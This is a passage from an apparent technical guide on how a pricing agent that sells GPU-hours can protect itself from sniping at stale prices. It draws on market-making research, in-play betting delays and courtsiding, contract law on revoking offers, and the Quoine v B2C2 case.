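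The result assumes continuous trading and no fee. A fee protects the pool in the same way as a half-spread, since arbitrage pays only when the pool's price is wrong by more than the fee. *Optimal Dynamic Fees for Automated Market Makers* (2026) gives the share of blocks (the batches in which a blockchain processes transactions) that contain a profitable arbitrage trade as

$$\frac{1}{1 + f\sqrt{2\lambda/\sigma^2}},$$

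where $f$ is the fee and $\lambda$ the rate at which blocks arrive. The loss shrinks in roughly the same proportion. With 60% volatility, a fee of 5 basis points and a block every twelve seconds, the share is 34% and the yearly loss about 1.5%. A fee of 30 basis points would cut the loss to about 0.4%, and one-second blocks at the lower fee would cut it to about 0.6%. These figures are rough, because the formula treats blocks as arriving at random whereas Ethereum's come at regular intervals.

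The pool cannot withdraw, but a depositor can take its tokens out. In Jia and Yu's model, the withdrawal comes too late if it is in the same block as the arbitrage trade, because the arbitrageur pays to go first. Shorter blocks give the depositor a better chance of getting into an earlier block. In July 2025, Base, a blockchain operated by the exchange Coinbase, cut its effective block time from two seconds to 200 milliseconds. To test the effect, Jia and Yu compared one large pool on Base with its counterpart on Arbitrum, a similar blockchain whose block time did not change.

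After the upgrade, the active depositor on Base took about a third as long to adjust its position, and its profit rose from roughly zero to about 0.7 basis points per dollar. But the amount on offer near the current price fell by 19%, and the cost of trading about one ether against the pool, before fees, rose by 47% from a very low level. Jia and Yu explain that the active depositor withdraws ahead of the arbitrage and shares in the fees the rest of the time, so passive depositors bear more of the losses and put in less money. The evidence comes from a single pool and a single upgrade, but it suggests that when one maker learns to withdraw in time, part of the saving comes at the expense of makers who stay.

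### How much a slow maker would have to refuse

A private maker has another defense that a pool lacks, which is to refuse orders that look like sniping. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* estimates how good it would have to be at this. The study covers 1.7 million trades between June and August 2026 in four pools that exchange ether for USDC, and it takes the price on Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, as the reference price. A maker breaks even in its model when

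$$(1-\theta)\,s = \theta\,(1-\eta)\,A_h(s).$$

Here $\theta$ is the share of potential orders that come from fast takers, who see the latest reference price, and $\eta$ is the share of those takers that the maker refuses. The left side is the income from ordinary customers and the right side is the loss to fast takers, so this is the break-even condition from the start of the section, counted per order instead of per hour. A pool has to accept everybody, so its $\eta$ is zero. At a twelve-second exposure, it would need a half-spread of about 0.5 basis points to break even if a quarter of potential orders came from fast takers, and 3.8 if nine-tenths did.

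Suppose one maker's prices are twelve seconds old when takers can act on them, and another's are one second old. To offer the same spread, the slower maker would have to refuse 84.5% of fast takers. If price changes followed a bell curve, it would have to refuse only 71.1%.

The figure is higher because the Binance price moved in bursts. It did not change at all in 73.4% of seconds, and most of the variation came from rare large moves. Excess kurtosis, which measures how much extreme moves matter and is zero for a bell curve, was 154. The average one-second move was only 43% of what a bell curve with the same volatility would give. The average twelve-second move was 80%, because quiet and busy seconds average out over the longer period. A maker with fresh prices therefore loses nothing to price moves in most seconds, and its advantage over the slower maker is larger than a bell curve implies.

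A designer should therefore estimate losses from recorded price changes rather than a bell curve if possible. In these data, the bell curve overstated the half-spread a pool needs when fast takers were a minority and understated it when they made up more than about three-quarters of potential orders.

The study could not measure the share of fast takers but estimates it was at most about a quarter. Anywhere in that range, the required refusal rate stays between 84.5% and 85.2%. A more serious limitation is that the model's maker refuses fast takers at no cost and never turns away an ordinary customer by mistake. A withdrawal rule does turn away ordinary customers, because it refuses everybody for a while. If a rule avoids 80% of sniping orders but also loses 20% of ordinary ones, the ratio of snipers to customers falls by 75%, and the rule narrows the spread no more than a perfect filter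 that stops 75% of snipers would. A twelve-second maker using that rule would still not be competitive with a one-second maker.

Trades in the four pools also show directly who gets the stale prices. The study counts the market as trending when the Binance price has moved by more than 10 basis points in the past minute, which happened about 11% of the time. It measures trading cost by the effective spread, which is twice the gap between the taker's price and the current Binance midpoint. In trending periods, takers who traded with the trend (buying while the price rose, for example) had an effective spread 11.1 basis points lower than takers who traded against it. In the raw averages, takers who traded with the trend did slightly better than the Binance midpoint, while those who traded against it paid about 7 basis points.

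The gap was in the same direction in all four pools. When the researchers shifted the record of trends by an hour or more, so that it no longer matched the trades, the gap never exceeded 1.1 basis points in 500 attempts. The with-trend takers were buying at a price that was already out of date. They do not seem to have been good forecasters, because the price moved no further in their favor in the five seconds after the trade. This suggests that a maker that can withdraw its offers should take down its offer to sell in a rising market, and can probably leave its bid in place.

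### When no price works

So far the agent could always raise its price instead of withdrawing. Glosten and Milgrom showed that raising the price can fail if ordinary customers are sensitive to price. In their example, a share will turn out to be worth either $1 or $11. Suppose the chance of $11 is 30%, so the share is worth $4 on average, and 30% of the people who arrive are insiders who know the outcome. The most that each of the others will pay is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $8.

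If the dealer asks $6, it gains $2 from each ordinary buyer, but only a quarter of ordinary traders will pay that much, so it gains 35 cents per arrival. It loses $5 to insiders whenever the share is worth $11, or 45 cents per arrival. Asking $7 reduces the loss to 36 cents but also reduces the gain to 26 cents. The dealer comes closest to breaking even at about $6.50, where it still loses 8 cents per arrival, so it can avoid losing money only by asking a price at which nobody buys. If ordinary traders bought half the time at any price, an ask of $5.43 would cover the losses, and some price would cover them however many insiders there were.

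The GPU agent can end up in the same position. Suppose its customers will pay at most $2.15. At that price it earns $9 an hour and loses $5 each time the wholesale price jumps to $2.40, so it breaks even at 1.8 jumps an hour. Above that rate, every price either loses money or attracts no customers. The agent then has to withdraw its offer unless it can sell the bot fewer than 20 hours at a time.

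In Glosten and Milgrom's model, a closed market tends to stay closed because, without trades, the dealer learns nothing about what the insiders know. The market reopens only when the insiders leave or the news gets out some other way. Snipers create a milder problem, because the agent can still watch the wholesale price while its offers are withdrawn and notice when the jumps have become rarer.

Glosten and Milgrom also point out that a market closes partly because the dealer is required to break even on every trade. A dealer that could offset losses on some trades with profits on others might keep the market open, to everyone's benefit. The GPU agent could do the same if its customers are worth keeping. At $2.10 and five jumps an hour, it loses $24 an hour by staying. If it withdraws for the hour, it turns away 60 customers. If one in ten of them leaves for good, and each of those would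 have brought in another $10, the agent loses $60 in future earnings.

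## Live events and broadcast delay

The GPU agent could catch up with the bot by reading the wholesale price more often, since both use the same source. In live sport, reading more often may not help, because some people get news of a goal or a point through faster channels than others.

Spectators at a tennis match know at once who won a point. The chair umpire enters the score on a handheld device, and data companies pass it on to bookmakers and other subscribers. The television picture arrives later, because equipment has to encode it, send it to the broadcaster and process it again before transmission. Brown (2012), in *Evidence of in-play insider trading on a UK betting exchange*, puts this lag at a few seconds and notes that Britain's terrestrial signal is noticeably faster than its satellite one. Internet streams usually come last, often tens of seconds behind play.

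The times below are illustrative, since real delays vary by tournament and channel. They are for a maker who needs one second to cancel and a spectator whose bet also arrives one second after the point.

| Maker follows the match by | News arrives after | Cancellation takes effect after | Spectator's head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umpire's data feed | 2 seconds | 3 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Television | 6 seconds | 7 seconds | 6 seconds |
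| Internet stream | 30 seconds | 31 seconds | 30 seconds |

Access to official data is therefore valuable. In August 2026 the data company Sportradar extended its official data and streaming to Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets (exchanges for contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens). *Sportradar Sells Polymarket 300,000 Matches a Year* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the deal came hours after the NFL, the American football league, excluded prediction markets from its data rights. A maker may have a fast feed in one sport and nothing better than television in another.

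### Courtsiding and betting after the result

Courtsiding means using what one sees at the venue to bet before the odds change. A spectator taps each point into a phone, and a partner or a program accepts any odds that have just become wrong. This is the sniping described in the first section, except that the advantage comes from a person at the venue instead of a fast connection. It happens mostly in tennis, often at minor, untelevised matches where bookmakers may have only a slow stream.

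The law gives makers little protection against courtsiding. At the 2014 Australian Open, police arrested a 22-year-old Briton who allegedly had a transmitting device sewn into his shorts, but the case against him collapsed within two months. The UK Gambling Commission does not consider courtsiding an offence. Tournaments can eject people, as the US Open did with 20 spectators in 2016, but an agent that posts odds should assume that somebody in the crowd is betting.

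Betting after the result is known is an older trick. Gamblers call it past posting, after the bugle call to the post before a horse race. In the 1940s, some Los Angeles bookmakers accepted bets until they heard the result themselves, a few minutes after the race. They let big customers bet in a soundproofed room whose only link to the outside was the bookmaker's telephone. One gang's accomplice, who had access to the newswire, would phone in a small bet on another race, worded as a code for the winner, and ask the bookmaker to repeat it. The bookmaker unwittingly read the result aloud to the customer in the room. The gang took at least $1 million. The bookmakers could have stopped the fraud by refusing bets once the race started, without getting results any faster.

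Traders in 2026 use similar methods. Michigan Public's *TV antennas and Super Bowl rehearsals* (2026) describes prediction-market traders who buy television antennas to gain a fraction of a second at live events, where people bet six-figure sums on which words a speaker will use. Another trader, Caden Booth, flew from Ohio to California and stood outside the Super Bowl stadium with a stopwatch during the national anthem rehearsal. He timed it at 104 seconds and won many thousands of dollars in a market on the anthem's length. A faster feed would not have helped the makers who took the other side, because no feed carried the rehearsal. They could have withdrawn their offers before the rehearsal if they had known when it was.

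### How bookmakers and exchanges defend themselves

Bookmakers commonly suspend betting when a team scores, when a referee awards a penalty, and while officials review a decision. They reopen with new odds once the situation is clear. Betfair, a British betting exchange where customers post odds for one another to accept, suspends its football markets after goals. *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* (2026) found that, in 100 matches from the 2024/25 season, Betfair prices had reacted to 97% of goals by the following minute and to 99% by the minute after. The goal and price times came from separate clocks and were recorded only to the minute, so part of that lag may be measurement error.

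Suspending a market after a goal doesn't stop bets that arrive between the goal and the suspension, so Betfair also holds each new bet briefly before processing it. The hold usually lasts 1 to 9 seconds and can reach 12, depending on the sport, according to *Why is there a delay when placing bets?*, a help page from Bet Angel, which makes software for Betfair traders. Betfair says the hold gives customers time to cancel their unmatched offers when conditions change.

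How long the hold must be follows from the table. A maker is safe if

hold > (time until the maker's cancellation takes effect) − (time until the spectator's bet arrives).

If bets are held for three seconds, a maker who reads the umpire's feed can cancel before the spectator's bet goes through. A maker watching television needs a hold of more than six seconds, and one watching a stream would need more than 30, so even Betfair's longest hold would be too short.

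A venue can also clear the book before play starts. According to its help page *Limit Orders*, Polymarket cancels all open orders on a sports market at the official start time, which protects traders who forgot about an earlier offer. However, Polymarket warns that start times can shift and that traders should watch their orders in case the cancellation does not happen as planned. If a game starts five minutes early and the venue follows the old schedule, anyone watching can trade against the forgotten offers during those five minutes.

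In June 2011 Betfair also imposed a charge of up to 60% on the future profits of the top 0.1% of profitable traders. Brown (2014), in *The Distribution of Information in Speculative Markets*, found that the charge seems to have driven some of them away. Such a charge discourages courtsiders, but it applies equally to people who are good at forecasting matches, and the market loses their information when they leave.

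### What the Betfair data show

Brown's 2012 study looked for signs of courtsiding in the 2008 Wimbledon final between Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal. Betfair customers matched about £49 million in bets on the winner. The study used prices for 36,752 separate seconds, from three and a half hours before the match until its end.

Brown compared two reasons a maker might fear other bettors. If some bettors see the points earlier, the danger is greatest while important points are being played. If some are merely better at working out what a result means, it is greatest just after the result, when everybody has the same facts and the quickest analysts are ahead. Brown treated the two tie-breaks as the important moments because they lasted 456 and 816 seconds, long enough for makers to realize what was at stake. The table gives average spreads in percentage points of implied probability, the chance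 of winning that corresponds to the odds.

| Period | Nadal to win | Federer to win | Federer to win 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before play and during rain breaks | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| During play | 0.61 | 0.62 | 2.78 |
| During tie-breaks | 0.98 | 1.31 | 11.70 |
| Five minutes after each tie-break | 0.52 | 0.46 | 2.33 |

Spreads widened in the tie-breaks and then fell below their average for the match. The pattern held in a regression that controlled for the previous second's spread and the amount of money on offer. In all four bets that Brown studied, spreads were wider during tie-breaks and narrower in the five minutes afterwards, though the narrowing was statistically significant in only two. Brown concludes that some people were betting on points before the public saw them. Betfair already held bets for one to five seconds at the time, so makers either found the hold too short or believed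 it was.

Brown acknowledges that the evidence is indirect, because it shows makers protecting themselves and not anyone courtsiding. The spreads could also have widened without courtsiding. A point in a tie-break moves the odds much more than a point early in the next set, and the option theory in the first section predicts wider spreads whenever the price is about to jump, provided that somebody is faster than the maker. That person could be a viewer with a quicker television signal. The maker's remedy is the same either way, but this makes the study weaker proof that people at the court were betting. Brown got similar results from the same analysis of three earlier matches, but had no video to confirm when the tie-breaks took place.

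*Adverse Selection, Speed Bumps and Asset Market Quality* (Brown and Yang, 2015) examines how trading changed when Betfair, which had been holding bets for more than a decade, lengthened the delay. Longer delays led to narrower spreads, more money on offer, more orders and a higher volume of bets. The increases in orders and volume are more surprising, since impatient customers might be expected to dislike waiting, but it seems that customers cared more about getting good odds. However, Betfair bases the delay on its own estimate of the broadcast lag, so the changes were not random, and the finding may not carry over to a venue that sets its delay for other reasons.

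The public also seems to lose little information when bets are held or suspended. Brown and Yang (2017) found in *The role of speculative trade in market efficiency* that trading volume on Betfair helped to predict race outcomes, but much of this effect came while the horses were running, when the result would have been known seconds later anyway.

### Who has to wait at prediction markets

Makers at prediction markets are also wary of live games. *The Case For Alternative Ordering Mechanisms in Prediction Markets*, an essay by humaninvariant in a personal newsletter, describes a live market with a 4-cent spread and only about $3,000 on offer. It compares this with ordinary basketball markets before the game, which have a 1-cent spread and much more money on offer, and attributes the difference to courtsiders.

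Polymarket's subsidies are consistent with this. For the college basketball tournament in March 2026, Polymarket paid makers in the main market on each game at a rate of $7,500 a day (about $310 an hour) in the 48 hours before the start and $60,000 a day ($2,500 an hour) during play. Only orders that stayed in the book for at least 3.5 seconds qualified, so a maker that cancelled at every sign of risk gave up some of the reward.

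Prices in live markets can also be wrong for much longer than a broadcast delay. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) compared live basketball contracts on Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, with a benchmark estimate of each team's chance of winning. When the benchmark moved by 10 points within a minute, the Kalshi price moved by only about 6.4 points in the same minute. If the benchmark is right, a taker could profit from stale offers without attending the game. But errors in the benchmark, or small mismatches between the two clocks, would make Kalshi's response look weaker than it was. The study also used the midpoint of the spread as the price, and a taker may not be able to trade at that price.

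Polymarket and Crypto.com both delay orders during games, but they differ in whose orders they delay. Crypto.com, a cryptocurrency exchange that also runs a prediction market in the United States, holds customers' orders for three seconds by default once a game's scheduled start has passed. The delay does not apply to market makers' quotes, according to its help page *Sports Event Trading*. The rule became controversial in December 2025 after Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Gets a 3-Second Head Start Over Retail in Event Bets* (2025). Crypto.com replied that the delay "supports liquidity and fairness", and Finance News Network's *Crypto.com Imposes Betting Delay for Some Users* reports that the company had cleared it in July with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these exchanges. Kalshi also filed for permission to delay orders, but said it had not decided whether to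 do so.

The case for the exemption is that makers who lose to courtsiders charge everybody more, so protecting them improves prices for ordinary customers. Brown and Yang's results support the delay, though not necessarily the exemption. Critics object that the delay affects all customers, including those at home who have no head start. Alfonso Straffon, a former sports trader quoted in MEXC's *Market makers exempt as Crypto.com slows retail wagers in live sports betting* (2025), pointed out that the delay also protects makers from people who correctly foresee a sudden move in the odds. Suspicion grew when Bloomberg Law's *Crypto.com Hiring Sports Market Maker to Trade Against Customers* (2025) reported that Crypto.com was recruiting for an in-house market-making team.

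Customers can lose money because of the hold. Suppose a customer accepts an offer at 50 cents and a goal is scored during the three seconds. The maker cancels if the contract is now worth 70 cents, but if it is worth 30 cents, the maker can leave the offer in place and gain 20 cents, unless a competitor has posted a lower price in the meantime. Customers therefore depend on competition among makers for protection, and that competition is weakest in the thin markets where courtsiding is worst.

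Whether the exemption goes too far depends on what it lets market makers do. They need to cancel offers and post new prices without waiting, or the order book would stay empty after every score. They do not need to accept other people's offers without waiting. If a market maker's new quote can trade immediately against a customer's stale offer, the exemption lets professionals snipe customers while customers cannot snipe them.

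Polymarket's rule avoids this because it depends on the type of order, not on who sends it. The hold applies to marketable orders, which would trade at once, and anyone may post a new standing offer without delay. Polymarket also holds acceptances briefly on some cryptocurrency price markets. The length of the hold has varied. Polymarket's help page gives three seconds, its developer documentation gave one second in spring 2026, and the length can now differ from market to market, according to the current version. That version also explains that a taker cannot cancel an order during the hold. Otherwise a taker could send an acceptance just before every point and cancel it whenever the point went the wrong way. This evidence suggests that holding every acceptance, with no exemptions, gives makers most of the protection they need, and that Crypto.com's exemption mainly gives professionals an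 advantage.

### Suspending before anyone knows the outcome

The venue decides whether to hold bets, but a maker can protect itself by withdrawing its offers before a moment it knows is dangerous. For example, it can withdraw before a penalty kick in football, because a minute or so usually passes between the referee's decision and the kick.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if the home team wins, and the team is about to take a penalty. The contract will be worth 75 cents if the team scores and 45 cents if it misses. Three in four penalties go in, so the fair price before the kick is 67.5 cents. A maker bids 67 and asks 68, which centers its quotes on the fair price. If the team scores, a courtsider buys at 68 and gains 7 cents. If it misses, the courtsider sells at 67 and gains 22 cents. The maker's expected loss is 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 22 = 10.75 cents per contract, while it earns half a cent from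 an ordinary customer. The maker would need about 22 ordinary trades to cover the loss on one contract traded with a courtsider, and it is unlikely to get them in a minute.

The maker can withdraw its offers before the kick, without predicting whether the penalty will go in. Even an agent that takes 20 seconds to notice the referee's decision and withdraw has time to spare at that point, though it would be far too slow after the kick.

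Other moments are known even further in advance, such as the reading of the result after a fight. *Polymarket UFC Blunder* (Francis, 2026), a report from the cryptocurrency press, describes a trader who turned $676 into $67,608 in seconds after a martial-arts announcer named the wrong winner. The trader must have paid about a cent for each contract that later paid a dollar. Makers who took the announcement as final sold those contracts for almost nothing, and faster news would only have led them to make the mistake sooner. Makers who withdrew their offers before the announcement and waited for official confirmation would have avoided that loss.

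Most goals come without warning. *Integrity at Stake* (2026) cites research suggesting that neither bookmakers nor bettors anticipate goals. It also reports that betting during play brings in around 40% of betting revenue, so a bookmaker cannot afford to close for the whole match. During open play, a maker has to rely on the venue's hold, small offers and a wider spread, and suspend only for penalties, reviews, tie-breaks and similar events. Even in tennis, the warning may be too short. Brown left out break points and set points because they might be over before makers could react.

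Outside sport, the GPU agent can likewise withdraw its offer just before the wholesaler's noon price revision. The revision could come early, however, as some games do. Polymarket publishes a free feed with a message whenever a match goes live, so an agent in a sports market can withdraw at the scheduled start or at that message, whichever comes first. The GPU agent may have no such message, so if the wholesaler is sometimes early, it should withdraw a few minutes before noon.

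## What the agent is allowed to withdraw

The agent is usually free to take the GPU offer down a few minutes before noon. In Britain, the United States and other common-law countries, a maker can withdraw, or revoke, an offer until somebody accepts it. Many civil-law countries instead hold the maker to its offer for a reasonable time unless it has reserved the right to withdraw. Under either system, some offers bind the maker for a stated period, and some makers must keep quoting for much of the day.

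### When a withdrawal takes effect

A withdrawal and an acceptance can cross in transit. Under the CISG, a 1980 UN convention on international sales of goods, a revocation works only if it "reaches the offeree before he has dispatched an acceptance" (CISG-online, *Art. 16 CISG*). For electronic messages, the CISG Advisory Council (2003), a group of scholars who interpret the convention, took this to mean that the revocation must enter the customer's server before the acceptance leaves it.

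This rule is harder on the maker than the rule on an exchange. Suppose an agent has emailed a price to a customer and every message takes 0.2 seconds. The agent sends its withdrawal at 12:00:22.6, and the customer's program sends an acceptance at 12:00:22.7. On an exchange the cancellation would arrive first, and there would be no trade. Under the convention the customer has a contract, because its program sent the acceptance before the withdrawal arrived at 12:00:22.8. The agent's exposure time therefore includes the time its withdrawal takes to reach the customer.

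GPU-hours are probably a service, so the convention would not cover them. English courts generally treat an acceptance sent by near-instant means as complete only when it arrives, but how far that rule extends to messages between programs is less settled. The agent can avoid the question by stating in its terms that an order counts when it reaches the API. The outcome then depends, as on an exchange, on whether the order or the withdrawal arrives first.

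The withdrawal also has to go to the right place. In its revised opinion, the CISG Advisory Council (2024) considers a message to have reached someone once they can retrieve it, at an address and in a format they have agreed to use. An email to a customer's complaints address may not count, and a mass mailing of the kind that spam filters usually catch may not either. This matters for an agent that wants to withdraw a thousand emailed quotes at once.

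The council noted in 2003 that the status of website prices is often uncertain. A price on a public page may be only an invitation to deal, in which case the customer makes the offer and the maker may refuse it. That is harder to argue when an API fills orders automatically, because the API works much like a ticket machine. English law has long treated the machine's owner as making an offer, which the customer accepts by putting in money.

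### Offers that stay open

In the United States, a promise to keep an offer open does not normally bind the party that makes it unless the other side gives something in return. Section 2-205 of the Uniform Commercial Code makes an exception for merchants who buy or sell goods. In New York's version, a merchant who promises in a signed record to keep an offer open cannot revoke it during the stated time, or for a reasonable time if none is stated, up to three months in either case (New York State Senate, *Section 2-205 Firm Offers*, 2026). The law required a "signed writing" until June 3, 2026 (Public.Law, *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-205*), and the new wording makes it clearer that an electronic message can qualify. An agent that sells graphics cards and emails "we will hold this price until Friday" under its company's name has probably bound the company until Friday.

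Such a promise can be expensive. An agent might offer to sell the asset from the section on costs, which has 60% yearly volatility, at 2 basis points above the market. If it promises to hold that price for a day, and a taker waits until the last moment to decide, the formula in that section gives an expected loss of about 124 basis points, some 60 times the margin.

An agent can make a firm offer by accident. Under article 16 of the CISG, an offer is irrevocable if it indicates that it is, "whether by stating a fixed time for acceptance or otherwise", or if the customer reasonably relied on it. "Valid until 12:00:30" could mean that the offer lapses then, or that the agent promises to keep it open until then. "This price lapses at 12:00:30 and we may withdraw it sooner" is safer. A clock time is better than "valid for 30 seconds" because, under the council's 2024 opinion, the 30 seconds may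 start when the offer leaves the agent or when it arrives, depending on whether the parties are communicating live.

The rule in CISG-online's *Art. 15 CISG* lets a party withdraw even a firm offer if the withdrawal arrives no later than the offer. This helped merchants who had mailed an offer and could then withdraw it by telegram, but an agent whose offer arrives in a fifth of a second has no faster way to send a withdrawal.

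### Contracts that nobody reviewed

The GPU company's sales are as binding as they would be if someone there looked at each one. Under Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every American state except New York has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did. New York has its own law on electronic records and signatures.

The model law on automated contracting from UNCITRAL (2025), the UN's commission on international trade law, binds nobody until a country enacts it. Under the law, courts may not refuse to enforce a contract merely because no person reviewed it or because its terms depend on changing data, such as a market price. The law attributes each action of an automated system to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. It covers systems that can respond differently to the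 same input, and the accompanying guide describes automated systems as tools with no will of their own.

An optional article bars the other side from relying on an agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. This would rarely protect a maker from sniping, because anyone who lets a program read prices every 30 seconds can expect it to sell at an old price sometimes. A misplaced decimal point that turns $2.10 into 21 cents is more likely to qualify.

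### Duties to honor quotes and to keep quoting

Rule 602 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the firm quote rule, requires an American share dealer that has published a bid or an ask to trade at that price, up to the published size, with any broker or dealer who sends it an order. The main exceptions apply when the dealer sent the exchange a revised quote before the order arrived, or when it was in the middle of another trade and revises its quote immediately afterwards. The dealer also does not have to honor its quote if the exchange has announced that market conditions prevent it from publishing accurate quotes, but the rule has no exception for a dealer whose own data was late.

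Rule 602 applies to quotes already posted and does not require anyone to post one. In the European Union, however, an agent that quotes often can acquire a duty to keep quoting under RTS 8, a regulation on market-making agreements. A firm that trades by algorithm must sign an agreement with the venue if it posts competitive bids and asks in a share for at least half the trading day, on at least half the days in a month. The agreement requires it to keep doing so for at least half of each day.

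RTS 8 suspends the duty in exceptional circumstances. These include

- volatility extreme enough to set off the venue's own brakes for most of the instruments in a segment
- war, strikes, civil unrest or cyber sabotage
- disorderly trading, such as serious delays in the venue's systems or a run of erroneous orders
- problems that keep the firm from managing its risks prudently, such as a broken data feed, trouble with capital, margin or clearing, or a ban on short selling that stops it from hedging.

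A market maker may stop quoting when its data feed breaks, but not merely because the price of its own instrument has become volatile. To stop for that reason, it has to use the half of the day when it isn't required to quote.

Options exchanges in the United States set their own quoting requirements for market makers. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Investors Exchange LLC; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2025) approved the rules of a new exchange, IEX Options. Registered market makers there must quote for 60% of the trading day, and specialists, the lead market makers whom the exchange appoints, must quote for 90%. If the exchange measures this by total time, a specialist can be absent for 39 minutes of a six-and-a-half-hour day, enough for 117 withdrawals of 20 seconds each. A registered market maker can be absent for 156 minutes, enough for 468 such withdrawals.

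Specialists accept the stricter duty because they get more of the trades. When a specialist is quoting at the best price in the country, it can claim 60% of what is left after ordinary customers' orders if one competitor is quoting the same price, and 40% if there are more. It can also take the whole of most orders for five contracts or fewer. (The exchange offers makers some protection of its own against trades at stale prices.)

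### Quoine v B2C2

In April 2017, the market on a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange broke down when its main market maker stopped placing orders. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whether the resulting trades stood.

Quoine ran the exchange and, by its chief technical officer's estimate, made about 98% of the market-making trades on it. Its quoting program took prices from other exchanges. On April 13 Quoine changed the passwords of several systems and forgot to update the program, which could no longer get those prices and stopped posting new offers to trade ether for bitcoin. No alert went out because alerts were turned off. Over the next six days, traders used up the remaining offers.

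B2C2, another market maker, set its prices with a program that used the twenty best orders in the book. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had foreseen that the book might be empty one day and had given the program a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, compared with a going rate of about 0.04.

On the night of April 19, Quoine's system calculated from the thin order book that two customers who had borrowed ether might not be able to repay it. It automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best available price, which by then was B2C2's. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth some 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin. That was roughly 250 times the market rate, and far more bitcoin than the customers had. At 6:15 the next morning, B2C2 emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine canceled the trades that day, and B2C2 sued.

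Quoine's terms weakened its case because they stated that a filled order was irreversible. Quoine pointed to a risk statement on its website warning that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value". The court held that this statement had never become part of the contract, since Quoine had uploaded it without telling users that their terms had changed. Even if it had been part of the contract, the judges thought it covered only cases where the system produced a price that the user had not intended. They rejected the idea that Quoine could check other people's trades for reasonableness.

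Quoine's main defense was that the two customers had traded by mistake. In Singapore, one side's mistake can undo a contract if the other side knew of it, or if the other side should have known of it and behaved unconscionably. The mistake normally has to concern a term of the contract, though the court left open whether a wider rule applies when the other side only should have known. The judges drew on an English case from 1871 in which a racehorse trainer bought new oats, believing they were old. A seller who sees that a buyer is wrong about the goods need not correct him, unless the seller knows the buyer thinks the contract promises old oats. Quoine's customers were wrong about how the exchange would behave, not about a term, and both programs had done what they were built to do.

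No person at B2C2 took part in the trades, so to decide what B2C2 had known, the court looked at the state of mind of its programmer, Boonen. The test was whether, when he wrote the program, he knew or should have known that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to profit from that. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen had first used a much higher number, then 50, then 10, and had not thought it likely that anyone would trade at such a price.

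A programmer who learns of a mistake while the program is running, and leaves it running to profit from the mistake, is in the same position as one who planned to do so from the start. The court found no sign that Boonen knew of the fault before the trades, and the email showed only what he thought afterwards. The majority of four judges therefore upheld B2C2's claim for breach of contract, though B2C2 lost a separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin in trust.

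Jonathan Mance dissented. He thought it artificial to ask what a programmer had foreseen when the question was what had gone wrong that night. He would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could only have concluded that the trades resulted from a serious error. B2C2's email showed that it had recognized such an error at once. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and he would have let Quoine reverse the trades, provided that no innocent third party was harmed. That condition could matter because B2C2's software had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before the reversal, although nobody argued that this should prevent the reversal.

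Mance's test gives the fairer result when a price is 250 times too high, but it would not help a maker with an ordinary stale offer. If the GPU agent sells at $2.10 just after the wholesale price has jumped to $2.40, a reasonable trader sees a slow seller, not a breakdown. The majority's test would not help either. The sniper's programmer knows that the bot will buy from sellers who are behind the market, but the agent meant to post $2.10, so it made no mistake about a term. The majority also refused to give the parties "another last look" at a deal they had left to their programs, because the parties had not bargained for one.

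The reasoning about the programmer's mind applies to deterministic programs, which always respond to the same input in the same way. It may not apply to agents built on language models, and the trial judge expected the law to develop for such systems. Until it does, a company should assume that any offer its agent makes counts as the company's own.

### Sorting the offers

The designer should sort every offer the agent can make into one of three groups. An offer that fits two groups goes in the stricter one.

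| Group | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Freely revocable | The $2.10 price on the API | Withdraw at any time before an order arrives |
| Bound for a stated time | A quote that the agent promised to hold until Friday | Wait for the time to run out |
| Under a duty to quote | A specialist's bids and asks on an options exchange | Withdraw within the quota or for a listed reason |

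Only the software around the agent should be able to change an offer's group. A language model that can write to customers can also promise to hold a price, so the software should check outgoing messages for such promises and either move the offer to the second group or block the message. For each promise that goes out, the agent should buy the hours wholesale at once or charge enough to cover the risk. For quotes under a duty, the agent should keep a running count of its absences that day and record the reason for each. It should also use its quota sparingly in the morning, since it may need more in the afternoon.

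The suspension terms belong in the offer, so that the customer's program receives them with the price. Quoine had put its escape clause on a separate page. For the GPU agent, the terms could read: "This price expires at the time shown. We may withdraw it sooner, and we do not sell between 11:55 and 12:05. An order counts when it reaches our API, and we will honor every order that arrives before we withdraw." The terms do not need to state exactly how old the data must be before the agent stops selling, because that detail would mainly help someone who wanted to make it stop. The company should notify existing customers of any change to the terms before relying on it.

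## Choosing between expiry, a wider price, a smaller size and full withdrawal

An agent that may withdraw an offer can instead leave it up, raise the price, sell less at a time, set an earlier expiry time, or quote only to customers who ask. Full withdrawal turns everybody away, so the designer should first check whether a milder option would be enough.

The choice makes a large difference to the GPU agent's profit. As before, the agent sells at $2.10, ordinary customers bring in $6 an hour, and the bot buys 20 hours whenever the wholesale price jumps from $2.00 to $2.40. Suppose half the customers would leave if the agent charged $2.20. The table gives the agent's profit per hour.

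| Response | One jump every two hours | Two jumps an hour | Six jumps an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the offer as it is | $3.00 | -$6.00 | -$30.00 |
| Raise the price to $2.20 | $4.00 | -$2.00 | -$18.00 |
| Sell at most 5 hours between readings | $5.25 | $3.00 | -$3.00 |
| Raise the price and limit sales | $5.50 | $4.00 | $0.00 |
| Withdraw | $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 |

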